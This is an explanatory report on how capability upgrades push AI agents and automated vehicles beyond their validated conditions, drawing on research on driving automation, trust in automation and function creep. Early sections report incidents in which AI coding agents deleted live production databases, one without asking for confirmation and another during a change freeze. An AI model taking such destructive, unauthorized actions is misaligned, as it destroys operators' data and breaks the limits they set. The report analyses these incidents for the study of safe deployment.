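# Capability upgrades and the use of AI systems outside their tested conditions

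## What it means to use a system outside its tested conditions

Makers test a technical system under particular conditions, and people often use it under others. For example, a driver may switch on a motorway feature in a city street, or a doctor may prescribe a medicine for a disease it isn't approved to treat. Such use can do harm because test results may not hold in the new setting, but it can also be beneficial, since makers sometimes set narrow limits or never test a valuable use. Use often moves outside the tested conditions after an upgrade, meaning a change to a system already in service that extends where it works, how long it acts unsupervised or what it can act on.

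In April 2026, an AI coding tool deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the tool (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model) was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. After encountering a login credential that did not match, it deleted a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, relays founder Jer Crane's account that the deletion took nine seconds, the tool did not ask for confirmation first, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Two days after the incident, Crane confirmed that the company had its data back.

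High scores on coding tests are good evidence that a model can write and repair programs, but poor evidence of what it will do when a login fails and it has access to a live database.

### Where the evidence applies

A system's validated conditions are the tasks, users and surroundings for which someone has tested its performance and found it acceptable. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat a performance claim as incomplete without these conditions. One of their examples compares Waymo's robotaxis, over 7.14 million miles without a human at the wheel, with human drivers. The comparison's validity depends on where and in what conditions the cars drove, so extending the result to other roads or weather requires more evidence.

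Engineers of automated vehicles write down such a boundary in advance and call it the operational design domain, or ODD. *J3016* (2018), SAE International's classification of driving automation, provides the usual definition of an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system or one of its features. These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, road type and traffic. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle drives only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. In another, a truck carries parts by day along one prescribed route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

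An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, which can be broader than the conditions it has been tested in. Guidance from the University of York closes that gap by having developers demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who cannot demonstrate this sufficiently may have to narrow the conditions. The ODD matches the validated conditions only after this work is done.

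Medicine has an older version of this idea, called intended use, which is the purpose a maker declares for its product. Testing and approval are based on that purpose. Off-label use is the lawful use of an approved drug or device for a purpose, dose or patient group its approval does not cover. It can still have good evidence behind it, because researchers may have studied a use carefully without any company submitting it to a regulator.

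For AI models, the nearest equivalent is the documentation a developer publishes about training, testing and recommended uses. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi argues that AI systems in health care should carry labels like those on prescription drugs, stating when, where and how they are meant to be used. If a developer has evaluated a language model for reading clinical notes and proposing billing codes, the label could disclose that the model tends to overbill for certain conditions. In her view, a hospital shouldn't also use that model to decide which patients see a specialist, although nothing in the software would prevent it. An ODD, a drug label and a model's documentation all link evidence to the conditions in which it was gathered.

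### Supervision, agents and tools

The consequences of a system leaving its domain depend on who is there to notice. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, corrects the system's mistakes and does the rest of the driving. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its domain and needs no driver there. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) specifies that a Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself if it fails or leaves its domain. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for doing this, and may also be the person who took the system out of its domain.

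Level and domain are separate properties, so a company can raise the level without changing the domain, or the reverse. SAE International calls a pairing of the two a "usage specification", for instance Level 4 automation in designated urban centres.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A tool is any software the model can operate, such as a browser, a file editor, a command line or a connection to a payment system. An agent with tools can change files, accounts and databases directly, whereas a chatbot without tools produces text and a person decides what to do with it. An approval prompt is a message that asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. With auto-approve switched on, the agent acts without waiting for the user's answer.

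### Reach, autonomy and tool access

Upgrades come in three kinds, and they can arrive separately or together.

- **Reach** is where the system works. A carmaker sends out a software update, and a feature that ran only on motorways now also runs on city streets.
- **Autonomy** is how long the system acts unsupervised. A coding agent that used to ask before every command gains an auto-approve setting and works through the afternoon alone.
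- **Tool access** is what the system can act on. An agent that could edit files on one laptop receives the password to the company's customer database.

Driving research has had little need of the last category, because a car's actions hardly change beyond steering, braking and accelerating. That category is central to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), whose lead author formerly ran the US federal agency that supervises national banks. They rank an agent's possible actions in twelve classes, mainly by how hard each is to reverse. Reading records ranks lowest, moving money ranks higher because it is irreversible, and changing permissions and creating further agents rank highest. On this scale, an upgrade that adds autonomy is not always more dangerous than one that adds new kinds of action. Judged by its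 actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

An earlier accident shows why it helps to know which kind of upgrade is at fault. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the agent, later recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The company then began to separate development and production databases automatically, which reduces the agent's tool access without changing its programming ability.

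A developer may also replace the underlying model with a better one without changing the system's reach, autonomy or tools. This change fits none of the three categories, but Hsu and colleagues would still consider the system's reliability no longer settled if the new model could alter the tested behaviour.

### Three routes to wider use

Domain widening is growth in the range of conditions in which people actually use a system. Sometimes users cause it by exceeding a limit the maker has stated, as when a driver uses a motorway feature in town or a doctor prescribes a drug off-label.

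Sometimes the developer extends the system's use to new conditions, as when a robotaxi company opens service in a second city or a software firm announces that its agent can now handle invoices. Testing the system in the new conditions first expands the validated range to cover the new use. If the company announces the new use before testing it, every customer who follows the instructions is outside the tested range without knowing it.

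Sometimes a system has no stated limits to exceed. This is usual for general-purpose models, because their makers sell them on flexibility and could not list everything people might ask of them. Terms of service usually forbid harmful uses but don't specify which of the permitted uses have been tested. A teacher who marks essays with a chatbot and an engineer who checks a bridge calculation with it may both be following the rules, but neither can look up whether the evidence covers their task. The lack of stated limits also causes problems for laws that base a maker's duties on a product's declared purpose.

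In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without a defined operating envelope, because it has too many applications and risks. Aviation authorities, for comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposed writing an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems that would list the field of application, the people involved, the interfaces, the legally protected groups whom errors might hurt, and the assets at stake. Assessors would then examine each intended use separately. The drawback is the amount of work, since a model deployed for forty purposes would need forty assessments.

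### Writing domains for AI systems

Rules based on such boundaries are most developed in driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, including a shared method for validating vehicles. Two proposals from the same year would apply the idea of a stated domain to other fields.

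Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, argue in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that every application of AI would benefit from an operational design domain (ODD). Their simplest example is a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the image's brightness, its rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and the position of the piece (up to 5 millimetres out of place). Software can measure all three, so it can flag a photograph outside these limits before anyone relies on the model's verdict. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues concede that engineers who have to retrain the model because conditions have drifted must also revise the ODD, which is slow and expensive.

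A bank's agent has no such convenient measurements. Hsu and colleagues describe its domain by use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and the cost of failure, and they list 52 candidate use cases across nine lines of business. The domain is then one part of a larger claim about a particular deployment D:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the level of autonomy, O is the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the set of controls around the agent, such as spending caps and approval prompts. The institution claims that the agent works reliably within all of these limits at once. The claim no longer holds if the agent operates outside any of them. Changes such as expanding to a new domain, adding a more consequential class of action or removing a critical control ordinarily void it too. These three changes correspond closely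 to upgrades of reach, tool access and autonomy.

The scheme has two weak points. First, its lowest level of assurance only requires an institution to compile its own documents and settings, so a bank could have a statement of limits that no test has validated. (Higher levels require tests by the bank, then by an independent assessor.) Second, a system may fail to detect that it is being used outside its limits. A market-research agent should refuse a request to deal with margin calls (demands that an investor put up more money), because that is a different use case. A weld camera can measure brightness, but the agent has to interpret a request in ordinary language and may misinterpret it.

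The idea is even harder to apply to general-purpose platforms. Stripe, the payments company, runs an internal platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams keep building new agents on it. Hsu and colleagues accept that a single profile for such a platform would be too broad to restrict anything. They instead propose a ceiling, which consists of a maximum level of autonomy for every agent on the platform and a set of actions that the software makes impossible. The ceiling limits damage but gives no assurance that any particular agent does its work well.

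### Inattention inside the domain

Using a system outside its intended conditions is different from failing to supervise it. A driver who reads messages on a motorway while a motorway feature steers is using the feature where it was designed to work, but is not supervising it. If the driver watches the road closely while the same feature steers through a town, the feature is supervised but outside its intended conditions. People easily call both "misuse", and much of the evidence from driving concerns inattention. The remedies also differ. A camera that checks the driver's gaze addresses inattention, while a geofence, which warns the driver or blocks the feature based on location, addresses use on the wrong road.

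Overreliance means trusting a system more than its performance in the given conditions warrants. It can lead people to monitor a system less closely or to use it outside its tested conditions, so evidence about one behaviour has some bearing on the other. But a finding that drivers look away more often on motorways does not show whether they also switch the system on where they should not.

The boundary between the two is less clear than the motorway example suggests. If a carmaker tested its system only with alert drivers, an inattentive driver is arguably outside the tested conditions too, because the users are part of those conditions. The ISO and SAE International taxonomy keeps the categories apart by defining each level by the role the design assigns, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver and the level stays the same. By contrast, if a bank's settings require human approval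 of every important action but the logs show people clicking "approve" by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent at the next level of autonomy. In their view, the bank has in effect given the agent more autonomy without anyone deciding to do so.

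## How an upgrade can extend use further than it extends safety

An upgrade can change both how often a system fails at a given task and which tasks people give it. A developer can measure the change in reliability before release, but the change in use depends on what users and managers do afterwards. If enough of the new work lies outside the validated conditions, total failures can rise even though the system has improved. Researchers who studied armies, ferries, cars, automation and databases have offered five explanations of why use spreads like this. They disagree mainly about whether people know they are taking a risk.

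### Pressure to use up an improvement

*Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) puts forward a "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations run every system at its capacity, so they soon use any improvement to work faster or take on more. Hollnagel (2018) credits the idea to Lawrence Hirschhorn, whom Woods also cites.

Woods's main illustration comes from a study of the Gulf War. Much of the military equipment was designed to ease operators' work and reduce their fatigue, but commanders used almost every advance to demand more of the operators. Woods removed the military terms from the study's account and argued that it could equally describe health care or air traffic control.

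The law summarises observations from many workplaces. It does not estimate how much of an improvement people will use up or specify what kind of work they will add. A team whose coding agent becomes twice as reliable might give it twice as many bug fixes, all within the tested conditions, or might widen the domain by starting to use it on the live database.

Woods also explains why developers may not anticipate this. They tend to assume that new technology will do one job better and leave everything else unchanged. In practice, people reorganise their work around the technology and compensate for its weaknesses. When people fail to compensate, developers see only human error.

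*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes workers as having some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits: the company must stay solvent, the workload must stay bearable, and the work must stay under control. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work toward the point where people lose control of it, and workers discover which shortcuts save time through everyday variation in how they do the job. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they last.

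Rasmussen expected that when engineers add a margin of safety, people adapt until they have used it up. Safety then depends on how easily people can recover after crossing the boundary of safe operation, so a redesign that makes loss of control more abrupt can leave them worse off than before. The PocketOS deletion happened too abruptly for anyone to step in.

People may also get no sign that they have gone too far. Hazardous systems usually have several safeguards, so when someone bypasses one, the others still prevent an accident and the shortcut looks harmless. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. At different times, separate decision makers had added equipment, accepted excess loads and passengers, and moved the ship to a port where it had to dock differently. Each was trying to save money or time and could not see the combined effect.

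Rasmussen concluded that most of the recent major accidents in large industrial systems appeared to come from running them outside the conditions that safety analysts had assumed. But his evidence comes from accidents, so it leaves out organisations that drifted just as far from those conditions without having one. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often such drift leads to an accident.

### Risk compensation

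In a related argument, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that individual drivers respond to safety devices by taking more risks, and that this had cancelled virtually the whole benefit of American car safety rules. In his analysis, some of the harm had moved from people inside cars to pedestrians.

Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Rasmussen cites studies in which road users partly or wholly offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. The psychologist Gerald Wilde explained such findings by proposing that people try to keep their perceived risk stable. Rasmussen doubted that drivers track anything as abstract as risk, and thought they respond to how well they can control the vehicle. If he is right, better brakes should change behaviour more than a stronger door would, because drivers can feel the brakes working.

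Full compensation, in which people give back the entire safety gain, fits poorly with the long-run record. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), report that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, a drop of 37%, and attribute much of the decline to better vehicle design. If drivers had fully compensated for safer vehicles, better design would not have lowered the death rate. The figures are still compatible with partial compensation, in which deaths fall by less than engineers expected.

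### Misplaced trust

The explanations so far apply even if everyone understands the technology. By contrast, the 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley concerns how people come to rely on automation too much or too little. They call overreliance "misuse" and neglecting automation that would help "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with it.

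Misuse in this sense can happen entirely inside the tested conditions. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), bring the term closer to domain widening. For them, misuse occurs when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. They also separate two ways in which trust can go wrong:

- **Poor calibration** means that a person trusts the automation more, or less, than its capabilities warrant.
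- **Poor functional specificity** means that a person doesn't distinguish between the system's functions, and so trusts all of them about equally.

An upgrade that delivers everything the developer promised can still cause trouble if users' trust isn't specific to the abilities that improved. Suppose a new model writes much better code but is no better at telling a live database from a test database. A user who notices the better code may trust the agent more in general and give it access to both databases.

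*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three mistakes people can make when they choose between a machine and manual work. They may not realise that they have a choice, they may misjudge how well each option would work, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. Better information should help with misjudgement, but it should do little for an operator who already knows the risk and has a deadline.

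### Function creep

*The concept of function creep* (2021), by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like more of the same, but the result is different in kind. For example, a company might have an agent summarise customer complaints, then rank them by urgency, and then issue refunds, perhaps without anyone having decided that software should control the company's money.

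An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate, and that people are wrong to treat it as an exception. If the essay is right, testing a system only for its original purpose will regularly miss part of its eventual use.

Koops's concern is also separate from failure rates. The refund agent might make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, but customers could still object that nobody had asked whether it should make the decisions, and a safety test would not resolve that objection.

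### Where the predictions differ

All five theories allow for wider use after an upgrade, but they differ on when to expect it and what would prevent it.

| Theory | Prediction after an upgrade | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched systems (Woods) | People add work, or speed it up, until the system is at capacity again | Workload and pace stay the same |
| Drift (Rasmussen) | Use moves gradually toward the limit, especially where cost pressure is high | Use stays well inside the limit despite strong pressure |
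| Risk compensation (Peltzman) | People behave less cautiously because they feel better protected | Behaviour stays the same after an improvement that people notice |
| Misuse (Parasuraman and Riley) | People rely on the system more than its performance justifies | People who understand the limits overuse the system just as much |
| Function creep (Koops) | The system acquires new purposes through small steps | People recognise and debate each new purpose before adopting it |

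The theories can all be true of the same upgrade. A manager under cost pressure may assign an agent to new work while the employee who supervises the agent trusts it too much. These causes still need different remedies. Accurate labels and training address misplaced trust, but if the manager's targets led to the new assignment, the company has to change the targets or restrict what the agent can do.

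### Counting failures before and after

A better system can produce more failures if people start using it outside its validated conditions. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, all inside its validated conditions, and fails at 1 in 1,000, or 10 a month. An upgrade halves that failure rate to 1 in 2,000. Use then grows to 12,000 tasks a month, of which 10% lie outside the validated conditions, where the agent fails at 1 in 50. The agent now fails about 29 times a month, and 24 of those failures occur outside the validated conditions.

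- Inside: 10,800 tasks × 1/2,000 = 5.4 failures
- Outside: 1,200 tasks × 1/50 = 24 failures
- Total: 29.4 failures

Failures have almost tripled, although the agent is now twice as reliable at its original work. Little of the increase comes from the larger number of tasks, since 12,000 tasks inside the validated conditions would have produced only 6 failures.

The outside share at which the average failure rate returns to its old level is easy to find. Let p₀ be the old failure rate, p₁ the new rate inside the validated conditions, q the rate outside them and s the share of tasks outside. The break-even share satisfies:

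(1 − s)p₁ + sq = p₀

s = (p₀ − p₁) / (q − p₁) = (0.001 − 0.0005) / (0.02 − 0.0005) ≈ 2.6%

If more than about 2.6% of tasks fall outside the tested conditions, the average task is more likely to fail than before the upgrade. Because there are also more tasks, keeping the total at 10 failures requires a lower share, about 1.7%.

Making the agent better at its original work doesn't help much. If it never failed inside the validated conditions, the break-even share would rise only to 5%, so with 10% of tasks outside those conditions, the average failure rate would still be higher than before. Improving the agent on the outside tasks would help much more. To restore the old average at a 10% share, the failure rate on those tasks would have to fall from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 180.

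The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure outside the tested conditions does five times as much harm as one inside them, perhaps because it deletes data instead of producing a faulty draft, the break-even share falls to about 0.5%.

### What people would have done instead

So far the example compares the agent only with its own past record and leaves out what would have happened to the 1,200 outside tasks if the agent hadn't done them. If people had done those tasks and failed at 1 in 30, they would have had 40 failures, compared with the agent's 24. Across all 12,000 tasks, there would be 45.4 failures with people doing the outside work and 29.4 with the agent doing everything. Widening the domain would then reduce harm, even though the agent's failure record looks far worse than before.

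The result depends on whether people would have done the tasks, and how well. If they would have failed at 1 in 100, handing the tasks to the agent would double the failures from 12 to 24. If nobody would have done the tasks, all 24 failures are additional, and someone has to weigh them against the value of the 1,176 tasks that succeeded.

Incident reports rarely settle this, because they record the agent's failures but not the ones it prevented. Lin and colleagues raise a related problem with the crash reports American regulators collect. A system that drives more miles or meets harder conditions has more chances to crash, so crash counts alone don't measure risk.

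### What a clean test record can rule out

Before release, a developer might hope to learn the outside failure rate from testing. A test without failures doesn't show that the rate is zero, however. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking how large p can be before that chance drops below 5%:

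(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That is reassuring only if future tasks resemble the tested ones. If only 30 of those trials lay outside the domain, the bound for tasks outside it is about 3/30, or 10%. The other 2,970 trials can't lower that bound unless there is reason to believe that success inside the domain predicts success outside it.

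Thirty trials can easily miss a serious weakness. The agent in the example fails 1 in 50 outside tasks, but it would pass all 30 trials about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). A developer would need around 150 outside trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A change in the mix of tasks can also make an accurate overall figure misleading. The 0.1% bound holds if 1% of real tasks fall outside the domain, as in the test. If that share rises to 10%, the same failure-free test is compatible with an overall failure rate of nearly 1%.

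AI agents further strain the assumptions behind this arithmetic. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. For instance, testers normally assume that the system they tested is the one in service. But an agent with memory can change from week to week without a declared update, and it may choose tools or sources that the testers never included.

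Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the task, a 20-step task fails about 2% of the time and a 200-step task about 18%. An upgrade that lets an agent work for longer can therefore take it outside its tested conditions, even if it is doing the same kind of work. Real steps are not independent, since each output becomes the next input. An agent may repair an early mistake or build on it, so developers can't reliably calculate how it will perform on long tasks from its results on short ones.

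Richard and colleagues argue that, if suitable methods mature, testers can still support narrower claims about agents, such as a claim about one bounded mission with limits that the software enforces. Some evidence will become available only when an agent is in service, so they want approval to include conditions under which the approval expires.

### The same problem on the road

Testing for a rare failure takes many more trials. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Against a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

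The test is easiest when the cars have no fatal crashes. If they did have some, and were 20% safer than human drivers, showing the difference would take about 11 billion miles (at 95% confidence, with an 80% chance of detecting it). Smaller differences take more driving to detect, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

A larger fleet would still have to cover 275 million miles, but 3,000 cars could do so in about five months under the same assumptions. Developers can also learn about less severe events much sooner. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for reported crashes.

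Kalra and Paddock used national averages to calculate these figures for vehicles that can drive wherever a person can. A car limited to certain roads has to be compared with human drivers on similar roads. If the company then adds snowy mountain roads, the car's earlier miles in dry cities may still be informative, since it uses much of the same software in both places. But the company needs other evidence to show that those miles are relevant to the new roads.

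For this reason, Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, tests of specific scenarios and pilot studies. They accept that some uncertainty will still remain at release and favour rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

### When wider use is justified

An upgrade may also make the system safe in new conditions. The worked example assumed that the agent became no better at outside tasks, but a more capable model often improves at work its developer didn't specifically target.

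For some tasks, a developer can feasibly test whether this has happened. In the example, the outside failure rate had to be no higher than about 1 in 180. By the 3/n rule, about 550 trials of the new tasks without a failure would establish this at 95% confidence. A good system could still fail this test. With a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have only about a 58% chance of passing, so a sensible developer would run more trials and allow for a few failures. Hundreds of trials are practical for many office and programming tasks, but most car companies can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before release. The case for waiting until the evidence is complete is therefore much stronger for the office agent than for the car.

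Kalra and Paddock point out that waiting can also do harm, because if a study fails to detect a real safety benefit, people go on dying in crashes that the new technology would have prevented. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that earlier deployment might help the cars improve faster and so save more lives overall. But a crash by an unready car could turn the public against the whole industry. How much delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how quickly the cars learn from real traffic and how many people their early mistakes would harm, and the mileage calculation can't provide either figure.

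Users also underuse automation. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit, and usage data suggest that people give AI agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say these alarms often arise because designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a warning system flags 95% of the tasks outside an agent's domain and 5% of those inside it. If 100 of 10,000 tasks are outside, users will see 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Many will learn to ignore the warnings or stop using the agent, even for work it does well.

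Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it. He thought that operating close to a known limit could be safer and more productive than relying on a wide margin that people gradually use up.

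## Experiments on how people judge what an AI system can do

The worked example in the last section assumed that users would give an improved agent tasks outside its validated conditions. Whether they do depends partly on how they judge its abilities. Few users have test results for their task, so they judge the system by what they have seen it do elsewhere. Researchers have studied this inference in online experiments, at a consulting firm and on a test track. Newer AI models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the findings about the models are more dated than those about people.

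### Carrying trust from one task to the next

The most direct test is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), in which 240 American adults worked with one simulated AI assistant on spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

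The assistant's accuracy differed so much between tasks that participants would have done best to start afresh with each one, but they only partly did so. For every 10 points higher a person's estimate was at the end of one task, their opening estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 85% would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate 12 to 16 points higher than someone who had finished the travel task at 45%, although the assistant got most of the grammar wrong.

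This confidence also wore off slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared participants with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They first asked each person how far a single right or wrong answer would move their estimate, and worked out from the reply how firmly the person held it. If a person holds the estimate m as firmly as if they had already seen n₀ answers, the t-th answer they observe should move it by

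(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 80% with n₀ = 7 should drop 10 points after a first wrong answer. Participants moved about half as far as the rule prescribes, which in this case would be 5 points. Too high a starting estimate can therefore survive several failures, and participants let the AI answer more often when they believed it was more accurate.

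Some carryover of trust between tasks is sensible with a real model, because one that summarises contracts well probably summarises leases well too. Biswas and colleagues used a complete reset of trust as the rational benchmark, which suits unrelated tasks but not related ones. Low trust also carries over, so a person who had just watched the assistant fail at grammar would tend to underuse it on pictures.

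Similarly, an older experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation works reasonably well for human colleagues. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans, but argues that this is not so in AI.

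People don't generalise from everything they see, though. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations about another. For most random pairs of questions, their expectations didn't change. These respondents saw only one answer, whereas participants in the 2026 experiment watched ten and learned the result each time, which may explain why they generalised their trust more widely.

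### Why a better model can attract worse choices

Vafa and colleagues also gave an example of how such generalising could make a better model perform worse in use. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers all the arithmetic and all the multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. B is at least as good as A on every question. But a user who sees what A can do gives it only arithmetic, while a user who sees B solve advanced problems may trust it with all of mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, A gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while B gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. B's user is therefore worse off only if the 100 mistakes do more harm than the 100 extra right answers do good.

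In general, a model's performance in use is

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of people's use of f that goes to question x, given what they believe about f. An ordinary benchmark fixes h in advance, so after an upgrade it measures only the change in t.

To study how people form these beliefs, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. They used the judgements to train BERT, a small language model, to predict when seeing the answer to one question would change a person's expectation about another. Given one pair of questions that changed a belief and one that didn't, BERT ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time. They then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared these estimates with the models' actual answers.

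The results depended on how cautious the user was. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who demands 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first at 0.392.

That gap is small, and it rests on estimated beliefs, since nobody in the study actually used a model for a task. The measure also leaves out GPT-4's advantage of making fewer errors. At the 99% setting, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. A model with fewer errors could therefore score slightly lower and still mislead people less often on the same set of questions. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its remaining mistakes easier to foresee.

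### Expecting AI to struggle where people struggle

People seem to judge how difficult a task will be for an AI by how difficult it is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, took 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

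Dreyfuss and Raux then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' predictions of success were about 3 points lower for ChatGPT and 6.5 points lower for a person. Accurate predictions for ChatGPT would not have changed. Participants also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem and gained more after a success on a hard one.

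This habit can lead to domain widening, because a success on something difficult looks like proof that the system can do everything easier. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 participants two kinds of mathematics task to delegate, with these success rates:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks people find easy | 78% | 66% |
| Tasks people find hard | 23% | 66% |

In this experiment, the best policy was to leave easy tasks to people and hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 choices, learned after each whether their pick had succeeded, and then committed to a final allocation of 20 tasks. The share who gave the AI both kinds of task was 34% when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The share who chose the best allocation was 55% with the chatbot version and 73% with the black box.

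Overreliance on the AI reduced successes only modestly here. The best allocation yields an average of 14.4 successes in 20 tasks, compared with 13.2 when the AI does every task and 10.1 when people do. The groups were small (59 and 58 people), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The same habit can discourage people from using a useful system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might have made and others were odd. Among parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odd ones. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so the odd mistakes made it look worse than it was.

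A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker effect on use. In it, 577 Americans saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made little difference, with average bids of 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce.

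Failures on easy tasks did lower participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on hard tasks. How hard a task is for humans may therefore influence what people say about AI more than what they will pay for it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care more about whether they can predict a tool than about whether it fails as a person would. People rely on calculators without hesitation, for example. The tasks ran roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could easily spot either pattern. If this explanation is right, a clear description of where a system fails would help users even when the failures seem strange.

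Human difficulty is a more misleading guide to performance for some AI models than for others. Dreyfuss and Raux's argument requires only that how hard a problem is for people can differ from how hard it is for AI, which their data support for ChatGPT 3.5 on one mathematics test. It does not require the stronger popular claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and the reverse. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested that claim empirically and that it has no predictive power. If a newer model fails mainly on problems that people also find hard, predicting its performance from human difficulty is less of a mistake.

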